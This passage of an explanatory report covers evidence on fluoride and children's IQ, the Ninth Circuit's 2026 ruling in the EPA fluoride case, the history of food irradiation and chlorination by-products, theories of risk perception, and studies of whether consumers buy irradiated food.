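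In the same research programme, *Prenatal Water Fluoride Exposure and Children’s Behavioral Problems* (Hernandez, Nigra and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in emotional and behavioural problems among 5,520 children, even when the fluoride in their mothers' water was above 0.7 milligrams per litre. The researchers had expected more problems at higher exposures. A smaller American study of 229 mothers and children, announced in the University of Florida's *Study explores association between fluoride exposure in pregnancy and neurobehavioral issues* (2024), had found more problems at age three when mothers had higher fluoride levels.

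The evidence so far suggests that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre has either no effect on IQ or one too small for these studies to measure reliably. This does not prove it safe, particularly during pregnancy. The official position looks much weaker on natural fluoride than on fluoridation. The EPA's legal limit for fluoride in drinking water is still 4 milligrams per litre, well above the level at which government reviewers found moderate evidence of lower IQ. In 2020 about 1.9 million Americans had water with at least 1.5 milligrams per litre of natural fluoride.

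### What did the courts decide?

In 2016 a coalition that included Food & Water Watch and the Fluoride Action Network petitioned the EPA to ban fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA refused, so the coalition sued. In September 2024 federal judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an "unreasonable risk" of lowering children's IQ. He ordered the EPA to act but let the agency choose how.

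Chen was asking whether the US target left a wide enough safety margin, so his finding need not contradict the National Toxicology Program, whose reviewers said they had too few data to judge that level. Regulators usually want exposure to a chemical to be no more than a tenth of the level known to cause harm, in case some people are more sensitive. Even if harm began only at 4 milligrams per litre, that margin would put the safe level at 0.4, below the US target. Chen wrote that his finding did not establish with certainty that fluoridated water is harmful.

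A tenfold margin makes sense for a contaminant, but less so for something added on purpose, because cutting the dose also removes a benefit. The law did not let Chen weigh that benefit against the risk.

On 21 May 2026, three judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out Chen's ruling in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). They objected to how he had run the case and did not decide whether fluoridation is safe. After a first trial in 2020, Chen paused the proceedings to wait for the National Toxicology Program's review, which both sides had agreed not to use. When both sides later asked him to decide on the evidence from the first trial, he declined and held a second one in 2024. The judges said courts should decide the case the parties bring, and that Chen had taken it over.

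The case has gone back to the district court, which must reconsider whether the opponents had the right to sue and rule using only the evidence from the first trial. The court therefore has to decide whether fluoride harms the brain without considering the government's most thorough review of that question. This may be fair to the parties, but the court's decision will be a poor guide to the science.

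### Where does the EPA's review stand?

The EPA is also reviewing fluoride under a separate law, the Safe Drinking Water Act. The agency set the current limit in 1986 and did not have to complete another full review until 2030, according to its *Fluoride in Drinking Water*. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, brought the work forward. The EPA's *Fluoride Toxicity Assessment Protocol* (2026) describes four steps: a plan, a detailed protocol, a draft assessment and a final one. The agency released the plan in January 2026 and the protocol on 3 August. By early December it had not published the draft, which still needs outside review and public comment.

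*Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment* (Dishaw, Austin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the EPA will assess fluoride, but not what the agency expects to find. The team searched 268,093 publications and identified 671 human studies of fluorosis or brain development. The agency will use the best of these to estimate how much fluoride a person can swallow every day for life without likely harm. It has to count all sources, because drinking water provides only about 40 to 70 per cent of Americans' fluoride.

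Dishaw and colleagues accept that fluoride can harm teeth and brain development, and they will not re-examine that question. They add that this doesn't mean the harm occurs at every dose. This is a sensible starting point, but news reports could easily blur the distinction. For example, "the EPA accepts that fluoride harms children's brains" would be misleading because it leaves out the dose.

The EPA's review will not consider how well fluoride prevents cavities. This is normal for a toxicity assessment, but the CDC may use the result in its fluoridation recommendations. If the EPA sets a very low safe dose, fluoridation could look unacceptable before anyone has compared the harm with the benefit. The American Dental Association has also complained that the EPA's plan left out recent studies that found no harm. The EPA says it will search the literature again before finishing the assessment,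 so studies such as Warren's could still be included.

### Does irradiation make food harmful?

Regulators did make a mistake with food irradiation. The FDA had approved the Army's irradiated canned bacon largely because of animal-feeding studies. When the Army later applied to irradiate ham, FDA scientists re-examined the data. They found harmful effects in some animals fed irradiated food, including fewer surviving young, and serious faults in how researchers had run some of the experiments. The agency withdrew the approval in 1968.

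The withdrawal of approval for irradiated bacon did not show that the bacon was harmful, because bad experiments can mislead in either direction. The Army hired Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories to settle the matter with new studies, but the work was unreliable. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the company's former officials of fraud over tests of other products.

By 1986 the FDA's reviewers had examined 441 toxicity studies of irradiated food and judged only five good enough to support safety on their own. Opponents have cited that number ever since, and their criticism of the early research is fair. But the FDA no longer relied mainly on animal feeding studies. Its chemists worked out which compounds radiation creates in food and in what amounts, and found that most of them also occur in cooked or untreated food. A large feeding study of chicken, treated with nearly 20 times the dose the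 FDA later allowed for poultry, also found no clear harm.

In 2008 and 2009, about 90 cats in Australia developed weak or paralysed hind legs after eating an imported dry food. Australian quarantine rules had required the food to be irradiated on arrival, at a dose of more than 50 kGy. The cats had damage to the protective coating around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Researchers in the United States had seen the same disease in laboratory cats fed irradiated diets, and some of those cats recovered when they went back to normal food. Australia stopped irradiating cat food in 2009.

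Regulators replied that people don't eat the way those cats did. The cats' food received dozens of times the dose used on fruit, and it made up most or all of their diet. Spices can receive up to 30 kGy, which is uncomfortably close to the cats' dose, but people eat them in small amounts. Dogs that ate similarly treated food did not fall ill, which suggests that cats are unusually sensitive.

Nobody has fully explained why, though. In 2011, the European Food Safety Authority's experts said they could not rule out that the cats' illness was relevant to people. They saw no immediate cause for concern, partly because Europeans ate so little irradiated food. That reason would weaken if people ate much more of it.

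Furan, the possible carcinogen that held up several irradiation petitions, is a less worrying example. The FDA handled the chemistry sensibly, though it handled the paperwork badly. In a reply printed in the GAO audit, it said that baking, roasting and grilling also produce furan. It found no detectable furan in the foods that companies were already allowed to irradiate. Breaded and battered seafood did form some, so officials asked the seafood industry to drop those products from its application.

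Some compounds in irradiated food are harder to dismiss by comparison with cooking. Irradiating fat forms small amounts of chemicals called 2-alkylcyclobutanones. Ordinary cooking doesn't seem to produce them, so inspectors use them to detect irradiated meat. In 2002 French and German researchers gave rats a chemical that causes colon cancer, and gave some of them 2-alkylcyclobutanones as well. After six months, the rats given both had more and larger tumours than those given only the carcinogen.

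The compounds did not cause tumours by themselves, but a substance that helps existing cancers grow would still be a concern. The study's main weaknesses are its very small groups and its doses, which were far above anything in a normal diet. European and American regulators noted that animals fed irradiated chicken, which contains these compounds, had not developed extra tumours. On this evidence the risk to people is probably negligible. It would still have been better to test the compounds thoroughly before the public heard about them from campaigners.

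### What did supporters of chlorine and pasteurisation miss?

For more than 60 years, chlorine's supporters missed that it reacts with natural organic matter in water to form chloroform and similar chemicals, known as trihalomethanes. The Dutch chemist Johannes Rook showed this in 1974, and EPA chemists reported the same thing that year. A survey of 80 American cities soon found the chemicals wherever utilities used chlorine. In 1976 the National Cancer Institute reported that chloroform caused cancer in rats and mice.

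The EPA responded in 1979 with a limit of 100 micrograms of trihalomethanes per litre for larger water systems. In 1998 it reduced the limit to 80 and added one for haloacetic acids, another group of by-products. Utilities could meet these limits without giving up disinfection. Many removed more organic matter before adding chlorine, and others switched to chloramine, which forms fewer of these by-products.

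Long-term exposure to trihalomethanes probably causes some bladder cancer, although the studies can't prove it. Cristina Villanueva and colleagues (2020) estimated that this exposure could account for about 5 per cent of cases in the European Union, or some 6,500 a year, which is between one and two for every 100,000 people. In 1895, when Jersey City was drinking from a polluted river, typhoid killed 80 people in every 100,000. Water engineers were right to use chlorine, but they could have prevented some cancers if they had known to remove the organic matter first.

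Reducing by-products can cause other problems. In 2000 the utility serving Washington, D.C., switched from chlorine to chloramine in its pipes. The change dissolved a crust that had been sealing in lead, and lead levels at many taps rose sharply. In 2005 Joel Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant attributed Peru's 1991 cholera epidemic mostly to run-down water and sewage systems. People often tell the story that Peru brought on the epidemic by stopping chlorination because of American warnings about cancer.

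Pasteurisation may also have a hidden drawback. A 2011 study of more than 8,000 European children found that those who drank raw farm milk were less likely to have asthma. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the milk from that of the rest of farm life, which also seems to protect children, but this is difficult. If raw milk contains something protective, a gentler treatment might preserve it while still killing dangerous bacteria. Nobody has shown that the benefit is large enough to justify the risk of a child catching *E. coli* from raw milk.

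### Did correcting mistakes cost public support?

The official who approved Jersey City's plant was wrong to say that chlorine left nothing harmful in the water, but no chemist of his day could have measured the by-products. The FDA's mistake over irradiated bacon was less excusable, because the agency already had the flawed studies when it approved the product. The Public Health Service's hasty judgement that fluoride protects teeth was right, but officials then took too long to update their estimate of the benefit and to look closely at possible effects on brain development.

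Chlorination lost very little support after the mistake about chlorine was corrected. The news about cancer helped persuade Congress to pass the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1974, and utilities kept disinfecting. This is encouraging but a weak test of public opinion, because regulators did not intend to let towns vote on whether to stop.

The reduction in the recommended fluoride level is a better test, since towns could respond by ending fluoridation. Opponents said the reduction proved them right. But the share of Americans on public water systems who had fluoridated water fell only slightly, from about 75 per cent in 2012, the year after the government proposed the change, to about 72 per cent in 2022, and the announcement may not have caused all of that decline.

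After the bacon decision, the FDA approved no other major use of irradiation until spices in 1983, and campaigners were still citing the old studies when irradiated beef reached supermarkets in 2000. But the decision mostly affected regulators and companies, and there is little sign that shoppers in 2000 knew about the canned bacon of the 1960s.

The IQ research has done more damage to fluoridation than any of these corrections. Warren and colleagues write that Taylor's pooled analysis featured prominently in decisions to end fluoridation, though most of the evidence concerned much higher doses. This may show that leaving a question open does harm, but it can't show that admitting mistakes does, because officials had not admitted a mistake at 0.7 milligrams per litre. The National Research Council, which advises the government, called for more research on fluoride and intelligence in 2006.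 Nearly 20 years passed before anyone published a large American study of IQ, and by then two states had banned fluoridation.

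## Why can a protective process seem riskier than the danger it prevents?

In a 1996 survey, 77 per cent of Americans called bacteria in food a serious health hazard and 29 per cent said the same of irradiation, according to *Consumer concerns* (1997), an article by the irradiation advocate Christine Bruhn. Still, 29 per cent is a lot for food that isn't known to have harmed anyone, and the figure can be much higher elsewhere. *Consumer Perception of Irradiated Food Products in the Abai Region of Kazakhstan* reports that 56 to 60 per cent of people there thought irradiated food was likely to harm their health, and that they were most concerned about baby food.

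Researchers have spent more than fifty years studying why people fear some small risks and ignore larger ones. Each of their explanations helps account for the fear of at least one of the processes in this report, but none covers them all.

### Do people object to risks they didn't choose?

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, argued in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969) that people tolerate far less risk when somebody else imposes it. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics should show what people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough estimate of the benefit in money. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from things imposed on them, such as electric power.

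Fluoridation fits the idea that people accept larger risks when they choose them. A keen skier can reasonably vote against a much smaller risk in the tap water, because that risk would be imposed on them. But Starr's figure is doubtful, because people may put up with a risk they have never heard of, and chosen risks differ from imposed ones in other ways.

One of those differences is fairness. *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) reports a survey of people in Norfolk, England, about 13 risks. Risks with higher average ratings for being involuntary also tended to have higher average ratings for being unfair, with a correlation of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. People who say they object to an imposed risk may therefore mean that it is unfair.

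### What makes radiation frightening?

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. These included whether people chose the risk, whether it could kill many at once and how well scientists understood it.

The researchers averaged the answers and looked for scales that rose and fell together. For example, people usually dreaded the hazards they thought most likely to kill. A statistical method called factor analysis combines overlapping scales like these into fewer scores, and two scores captured most of the differences between hazards. The researchers called one "dread", which covered gut fear, catastrophe and death, and the other "unknown", which covered risks that were new, delayed or poorly understood.

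*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 repeat of the study with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the risks had barely changed in 35 years. The table shows some of the average ratings. The first four columns are scored up to 7, while the overall risk scale starts at 10 and has no upper limit.

| Technology | Dreaded | Kills many at once | Involuntary | Unknown to those exposed | Overall risk |
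|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 64 |
| X-rays | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 20 |
| Vaccinations | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 20 |
| Food preservatives | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 17 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, and participants thought people understood the two risks about equally well, but the two differed greatly in how much dread they caused. Slovic (2012) points out in *The perception gap* that the public also worries little about radon, a natural radioactive gas. Most radiation experts rate radon and X-rays as riskier than the public does, and nuclear power as less risky. He attributes the gap partly to how much people trust whoever manages the technology, and partly to whether they see a benefit for themselves.

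A patient with a broken arm can see the point of an X-ray and probably trusts the doctor. Food irradiation lacks both advantages. Shoppers have never met the irradiation company, and *Evaluating Factors Explaining U.S. Consumers’ Behavioral Intentions toward Irradiated Ground Beef* notes that they value safe food but already expect it, so they see little personal benefit and often think irradiation mainly helps manufacturers and retailers. *Influencing Factors of Chinese Consumers' Acceptance of Irradiated Food* traces most of the fear to the word "irradiation", which people link with radiotherapy and cancer.

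Water treatment causes much less dread. Slovic's 1987 map of 81 hazards, based on the two factors, placed chlorination and fluoridation fairly close together, among risks that people did not dread but thought poorly understood. The map helps explain why irradiation seems worse than either, but not why fluoridation loses votes while chlorination is rarely put to a vote.

### Does disliking something make it seem dangerous?

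Another theory, called the affect heuristic, is that people judge the risks and benefits of something from the good or bad feeling they already have about it. Risky things often have large benefits, since few people would put up with them otherwise. But people tend to think that risky things have little benefit.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested the theory in two experiments. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including fluoridation and food irradiation. About half had 5.2 seconds for each answer before the computer began beeping, and the others had no time limit. The researchers expected hurried students to rely more on their feelings.

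If so, the tendency to see less benefit in items that seemed riskier should have been stronger among hurried students, and it generally was. The correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.12 for students who took their time and −0.37 for those in a hurry. The corresponding figures were −0.33 and −0.68 for fluoridation, and almost zero and −0.35 for food irradiation. The difference was slightly reversed for microwave ovens, but the groups were too small to tell much from any single item.

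The second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each and then rated them again. Each passage discussed only risk or only benefit. After students read a reassuring passage about nuclear safety, their average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. Their benefit rating rose from 5.3 to 6.0, although the passage had not mentioned benefits.

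The passages changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45 per cent of cases and in the opposite direction in 23 per cent. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who asked one group about risks and another about benefits, found no link between the two ratings. Some of the link in other studies may therefore come from asking the same person both questions.

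The affect heuristic is a particular problem for a protective process because safety is often its only benefit. Someone who dislikes the sound of irradiation may conclude that it is dangerous and does little good.

### Why do people prefer natural food?

The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues asked Americans in 2004 whether they preferred natural or artificial versions of foods and medicines. Many preferred the natural version, especially of food. Most of them kept that preference when told that the two were equally healthy, or even chemically identical, so health can't have been their only reason. Rozin also found that people judge naturalness more by what someone has done to a food than by what it contains, and that adding something makes a food seem less natural than removing something does.

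This helps to explain the appeal of raw milk. The description "untouched" can attract even buyers who couldn't tell raw milk from pasteurised, although pasteurisation should offend less than most processes because it adds nothing to milk and people have always heated food. Rozin's findings also suggest why it rarely helps to tell opponents of fluoridation that fluoride occurs naturally in water. They may object to someone adding fluoride, even if it is the same as the fluoride already there.

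How unnatural a process seems may affect its perceived risk more than dread does. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that adding a measure of "unnatural risk" considerably improved predictions of how risky people thought things were. Opposition to nuclear waste sites depends mostly on people seeing the hazard as unnatural, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), Sjöberg calls "Tampering with Nature" an important influence on whether people accept a technology.

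### Is causing harm worse than allowing it?

Many people judge harm caused by an action more severely than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described an imaginary disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but would itself kill some children. Many participants would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10. Some would not accept any deaths from it, even though refusing left the child at higher risk of dying.

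In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned the design of such studies and found little sign of the bias in their own. The size of the bias seems to depend a lot on how researchers ask the question.

Omission bias may be part of the reason Britain took about thirty years to make adding folic acid to flour compulsory. A minister can expect blame for any side effect of adding it, but is unlikely to be blamed for delaying, because the parents of a baby with spina bifida can't know whether fortified bread would have made a difference. Ministers also had to consider costs, doses and objections from the public.

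### Which food technologies worry people most?

Irradiation usually ranks among the most worrying food technologies. In a 2003 study, Armand Cardello, a US Army food scientist, asked people how concerned they were about 20 ways of processing or preserving food. Irradiation and genetic modification caused the most concern, and familiar methods such as pasteurisation much less. He also had people judge chocolate pudding after telling them how it had supposedly been treated. The more a technology worried them, the less they expected to like the pudding.

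How risky irradiation seems in a survey depends on what else is on the list. Bruhn cites a Gallup survey in which irradiation, food preservatives and chlorination caused similar levels of concern. Americans already consumed preservatives and chlorinated water every day, so that level of concern evidently doesn't stop people from using a product. Concern can also fade. In the late 1980s, 42 to 43 per cent of Americans called irradiation a serious hazard, but the share later fell to 29 per cent.

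Newer technologies can raise suspicion even when they don't use radiation. *Developing Food Consumer Attitudes towards Ionizing Radiation and Genetic Modification* says that many methods that seem less risky also raise concerns. A company that replaced irradiation with high pressure or electric pulses might meet less resistance, but it would still have to explain the new process to the public.

### When does trust replace knowledge?

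Most people can't judge the safety of an unseen process themselves, so they often have to decide whom to believe. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich studied this in 2000 by asking 91 students about 25 hazards. When students knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities responsible for it saw lower risks and higher benefits. Trust made no significant difference when students knew a lot about the hazard.

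This fits Sapolsky's theory of fluoridation votes, because people who know little about fluoride have no clear authority to trust when experts seem to disagree.

Trust is also easier to lose than to gain. In a 1993 paper, Slovic described asking students how 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news generally had more effect than good news. One reason he gave is that events that destroy trust, such as accidents, are specific and easy to notice, while good management mostly produces uneventful days. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that this asymmetry depended on the hazard and on whether the news concerned a particular event or a general policy.

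The asymmetry may help explain why the IQ research did so much damage to fluoridation, while chlorination survived the bad news about its by-products.

### How well do these theories explain individuals?

Dread and the other standard factors explain individuals' ratings much less well than the early studies suggested. Those studies averaged everyone's ratings before looking for patterns, which removes most of the disagreement between people. Sjöberg estimates that these factors explain only about 20 per cent of the variation in unaveraged ratings. *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches* calls the higher figures from averaged ratings "a statistical illusion".

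For example, suppose the nature of the hazard accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in ratings, and unrelated differences between people account for the other 80 per cent. Averaging the ratings of 100 people divides the second part by 100, to 0.8. The hazard then accounts for 20 parts out of 20.8, or 96 per cent of the remaining variation, even though each person's ratings are no easier to predict.

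Marris and colleagues also found weaker correlations in individuals' ratings than in averages. The correlation between how risky something seemed and how delayed its effects were was 0.74 using average ratings, but only 0.30 using 131 individuals' ratings of sunbathing. In the averages, unfair risks also tended to be rated unacceptable, but that link did not hold for individuals.

Defenders of the psychometric paradigm can partly answer this criticism. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) agrees that averaging inflates the results, but points out that most critics also changed the question from why some hazards seem worse than others to why some people worry more than others. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the standard factors explained individuals' judgments of risk better than researchers had thought. The averages still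 help explain why a country fears nuclear power more than X-rays, but they are a poor guide to which residents of a town will vote against fluoride. Those differences between residents can decide a close vote.

### When is a fear simply a mistake?

Words such as "bias" imply that the public is wrong, and sometimes it is. Someone who thinks an irradiated mango is radioactive is mistaken, and a good explanation may change their mind. But the objection that people haven't consented to fluoridation doesn't depend on a false belief, and neither does a preference for natural food over a chemically identical artificial version.

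Omission bias is also partly a moral view. Doctors and courts often treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, and few people consider this an error. A health official who counts only illnesses and deaths is also taking a moral position, that causing harm and failing to prevent it are equally bad.

Some of what looks like misunderstanding is suspicion. In focus groups that Marris and colleagues held alongside their survey, people felt strongly that governments and companies hid the extent of risks to protect their own interests. Explaining the science more clearly would not answer that accusation, but opening the records might.

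However, campaigners often combine a moral complaint with false information, as Food & Water did when it suggested that irradiated fruit might kill people, so not every objection is purely a matter of values. Officials can correct the false information while respecting the moral complaint.

### Which accepted processes should have failed?

Chlorination is the most obvious case these theories fail to explain. Utilities impose chlorine, an industrial chemical, on everyone. Armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Its by-products, which few people could name, may cause cancer decades later. If these features decided what people accept, chlorine would have been at least as unpopular as fluoride.

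Nearly every American kitchen has a microwave oven, although these ovens too use invisible radiation on food, and Slovic's 1987 map placed them near fluoridation. Microwaves can't break chemical bonds as gamma rays do, but this probably isn't why people buy the ovens. Compulsory folic acid in American flour also doesn't fit the pattern of public resistance, because it is an unseen additive that shoppers did not ask for.

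The theories fail partly because they mostly predict how risky something seems, which is only part of what people consider. In 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted its risk reduced. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link in 2013. Their participants rated handguns as the riskiest of the 30 items, but on average thought their current risk was about acceptable. The study had only 75 participants, so its results may not hold for Americans in general, but they suggest that people don't automatically demand action on the things they fear.

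Acceptance also depends on the benefits people can see and the choices they have. A microwave oven has the obvious benefit of heating dinner in a few minutes. Chlorine offers no such visible benefit to the person drinking the water, but its use never depended on persuading individual shoppers.

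## What do people choose when they are told about irradiation?

In surveys, roughly half of people say they would buy irradiated food, and the share can reach 80 or 90 per cent after researchers explain the benefits. Irradiated meat has never sold nearly that well. Shop trials and experimental auctions, in which people bid real money for food, give a better idea of what people choose when they have to pay. They suggest that most shoppers have no strong view of irradiation, and that the price, the packaging or the last thing they read can easily change their choice.

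### Has acceptance really doubled?

The broadest survey evidence is a 2025 systematic review that pooled 27 articles covering 24,474 people. *Consumer Perception of Irradiated Food Products in the Abai Region of Kazakhstan* summarises the review's main result as a rise in acceptance from about 33 per cent in 1992 to about 67 per cent in 2024.

That trend is weaker evidence of a change in attitudes than it seems, because the 27 articles do not follow the same people, or even the same countries, over time. The early studies were mostly American, and later ones came from countries such as Turkey, Poland and Egypt. Suppose 30 per cent of people in one country accept irradiated food and 70 per cent in another. If researchers survey the first country in 1992 and the second in 2024, acceptance appears to more than double, although nobody has changed their mind. Switching countries could also hide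 a real increase.

The reviewers also used the highest acceptance figure in each article, which researchers had often recorded after telling people about the benefits. If more of the recent studies did this, acceptance would appear to grow for that reason alone. The share of people who refused to buy irradiated food fell only slightly, from 19 to 16 per cent.

Wording makes a large difference too. In March 1998, 80 per cent of Americans in a national survey said they would buy food labelled "irradiated to destroy harmful bacteria", according to ProFood World. At about the same time, a government survey known as FoodNet found that only half would buy irradiated meat or poultry, and a quarter would pay extra for it (Frenzen, Majchrowicz and colleagues, 2000, *Consumer Acceptance of Irradiated Meat and Poultry Products*). The results of these two surveys differ by almost as much as those from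 the review's first and last years.

Repeating one survey in one place tests the trend more fairly. Researchers at the University of Georgia did this and found that 69 per cent of people were willing to buy irradiated products in 2003, up from 29 per cent in 1993. But Eustice and Bruhn mention that the 2003 survey had only 50 participants, all from around Atlanta, who had just eaten irradiated poultry.

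People can also say they would buy irradiated food while having serious doubts about it. In the Kazakh survey, nearly half of 420 people living around a former Soviet nuclear test site said they would buy it, although most thought it likely to harm them. Only 19 per cent knew that irradiated food does not become radioactive. No shop in Kazakhstan sold food labelled as irradiated, so none of them had ever had to decide whether to buy it.

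### What do Americans say now?

CDC staff ran two surveys and a set of focus groups in 2021 and 2022. In *Examining Age and Food Irradiation Knowledge as Influential Factors*, Crawford, Ablan and colleagues report a survey of 1,009 adults from August 2022. About two thirds had some familiarity with irradiation, including people who had heard of it but didn't know what it was. Some 56 per cent said that learning more about the benefits would probably influence whether they bought irradiated food. As Crawford and colleagues acknowledge, respondents were not asked whether it would make them more or less likely to buy.

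The second survey, from October 2022, asked whether people thought particular foods were contaminated. *Exploring Consumer Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Around Food Irradiation* (Ablan, Robyn and Marshall, 2025) gives the results for people who had heard of irradiation. Of those who thought ground beef was likely to carry dangerous germs, 56 per cent would consider buying it irradiated, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. The gap was similar for leafy greens. For chicken it was smaller, perhaps because people trust themselves to cook chicken properly, and could have been due to chance.

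Protection naturally appeals most to people who think they are in danger, which is awkward for shops that also sell ordinary beef.

*Focus Groups Exploring U.S. Adults’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Related to Irradiation* (Ablan, Low and colleagues, 2023) describes focus groups held with 56 people in March 2021. A moderator read out a favourable account of irradiation, then showed pictures of two packs of ground beef, one of them irradiated. Most people chose the ordinary beef when both packs cost $5.42 and came in the same kind of tray, but most chose the irradiated beef when it cost $4.35. Few were willing to pay $6.49 for it.

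Packaging mattered about as much as price. Whether or not the beef was irradiated, most people preferred a tray to a sealed plastic tube because they could see the meat. This is a problem for irradiated beef, which usually comes in tubes. Ablan and colleagues say that polystyrene, the usual material for meat trays, is not on the list of packaging approved for irradiation.

The focus groups may have been warier than the average shopper. The recruiters wanted a range of attitudes to food technology, and just over half of the participants said they avoided genetically modified food. The participants also weren't spending their own money. It is still striking that a favourable account from a health agency did not persuade most of them to pick irradiated beef at the same price.

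### What happened when shops sold it?

Irradiated fruit sold well in early trials. In 1986 Laurenzo's, a Florida supermarket, put a large sign over a display of irradiated mangoes and sold all 1,500 pounds in about three weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *First Irradiated Fruit on Market Sells Quickly* reports that customers paid up to $1.49 a pound, the most the shop had ever charged for mangoes. The produce manager got fewer complaints than he had expected. He had bought the mangoes for their quality and thought they were the best he'd had all year.

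In the best-known trial, on 28 March 1987, two supermarkets in southern California sold irradiated papayas beside papayas dipped in hot water to control insects. Customers bought 60 kilograms of the irradiated fruit that day and 5.1 kilograms of the other, according to *Irradiated Foods and the Consumer*, a fact sheet from ICGFI, an international advisory group on irradiation. Two thirds of the participating shoppers in Anaheim and four fifths in Irvine said they would buy irradiated papaya again.

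This ratio of more than 11 to 1, which supporters of irradiation often cite, is weak evidence that shoppers preferred irradiation itself. Growers had to pick papayas fairly green for the hot-water treatment, so the irradiated fruit may have sold better because it was riper. The trial also lasted only a day. It does show that people bought fruit they liked the look of even when it was described as "irradiated".

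Poultry is a harder test, because irradiated and ordinary chicken look much the same. Bruhn reports that in Kansas trials, up to 80 per cent of buyers chose irradiated poultry when it cost the same as ordinary poultry or less, but only about 20 per cent chose it when it cost 20 per cent more. Hoefer et al. (2006) cite a lower result from retail trials in which irradiated chicken took 43 per cent of sales at an equal price. If shoppers had picked packs at random, it would have taken about half, so these shoppers were close to indifferent.

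### How much does favourable information help?

Researchers have often tested whether telling people more about irradiation makes them more willing to buy irradiated food, and it nearly always does. In a Texas study from 2002 that Eustice and Bruhn describe, about half of the participants were willing to buy irradiated ground beef at first. The share rose to 88 per cent after they read some information and to 94 per cent after they read more.

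The effect also appears in experimental purchases. *Consumer acceptance of irradiated poultry* reports that the share of participants who bought irradiated chicken breasts rose from about 60 per cent to 83 per cent after a slide show, but that a poster made no difference.

The content of the information also matters. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Food Irradiation Messages* (2016) compared three statements in an online survey about irradiated beef and poultry. The one about benefits, such as fewer harmful bacteria, changed people's views the most. Answers to common questions, including whether irradiation makes food radioactive, had less effect. Reassurance may ease people's concerns without giving them a reason to buy irradiated food.

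Tasting irradiated food also seems to make people more willing to buy it. At the 2001 Minnesota State Fair, 39 per cent of 201 people said they would buy irradiated ground beef without trying it, and 89 per cent said they would after eating some. But people who accept a free burger from a beef promoter are probably not the most suspicious shoppers, and some may have answered favourably to be polite.

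The main weakness of these experiments is that participants heard only the case for irradiation. Outside the laboratory they could also have heard from opponents such as the campaign group Food & Water. Participants usually answered straight away, in front of the people who had just made the case to them.

### How does an auction work?

Economists at Iowa State University and elsewhere used a second-price auction to measure what people would pay for a real sandwich. In this kind of auction, everyone makes a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

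This rule makes it sensible to bid honestly. Suppose an irradiated sandwich is worth 50 cents more than an ordinary one to one bidder. If she bids 80 cents and somebody else bids 70, she wins but pays 70 cents for something worth 50. If she bids only 30 cents and the next person bids 40, she loses a sandwich she would happily have bought for 40. A bid of 50 cents avoids both mistakes. Fox, Hayes and colleagues explain in *Experimental Methods in Consumer Preference Studies* that participants first practised by bidding to swap one chocolate bar for another.

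In their early auctions, 44 people held an ordinary pork sandwich and could bid to swap it for an irradiated one. Another 44 held an irradiated sandwich and could bid for the reverse swap. Most participants were students, who seemed comfortable with irradiation. Only five of the 29 students with irradiated sandwiches bid to swap them, all for less than 15 cents.

The other adults' bids were more puzzling. In the first group, 11 out of 15 bid to get an irradiated sandwich, while in the second, 11 out of 15 bid to avoid one, some of them more than $2. The two small groups may have contained very different people by chance, or people at an auction may feel they ought to bid for whatever is on sale. Fox and colleagues warned that the samples were too small for general conclusions.

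### What happened when people heard both sides?

The most informative auction took place in Ames, Iowa, with 87 adults recruited from a random sample of households. Iowa State University's *Negative Information Outweighs Positive in Food Safety Controversies* (2001) describes the procedure:

1. Each person received an ordinary pork sandwich and a neutral description of irradiation and of *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm that people can catch from pork. The researchers guaranteed that the irradiated pork would not cause this infection.
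2. The researchers explained that everyone would have to eat one of the two kinds of sandwich before leaving.
3. Participants made sealed bids in five rounds to swap their sandwich for an irradiated one.
4. They then read something new. One group read a favourable text based on material from the American Council on Science and Health, which supports irradiation. Another read an unfavourable text based on material from Food & Water, and the largest group read both.
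5. Everyone bid in five more rounds. Any of the ten rounds could turn out to be the one that counted, so it made sense to take each of them seriously.

The favourable text said that irradiation could save lives and that the FDA, the American Medical Association and WHO had approved it. The unfavourable text repeated Food & Water's claims about cancer and lost nutrients, and added that proper cooking would kill the same germs.

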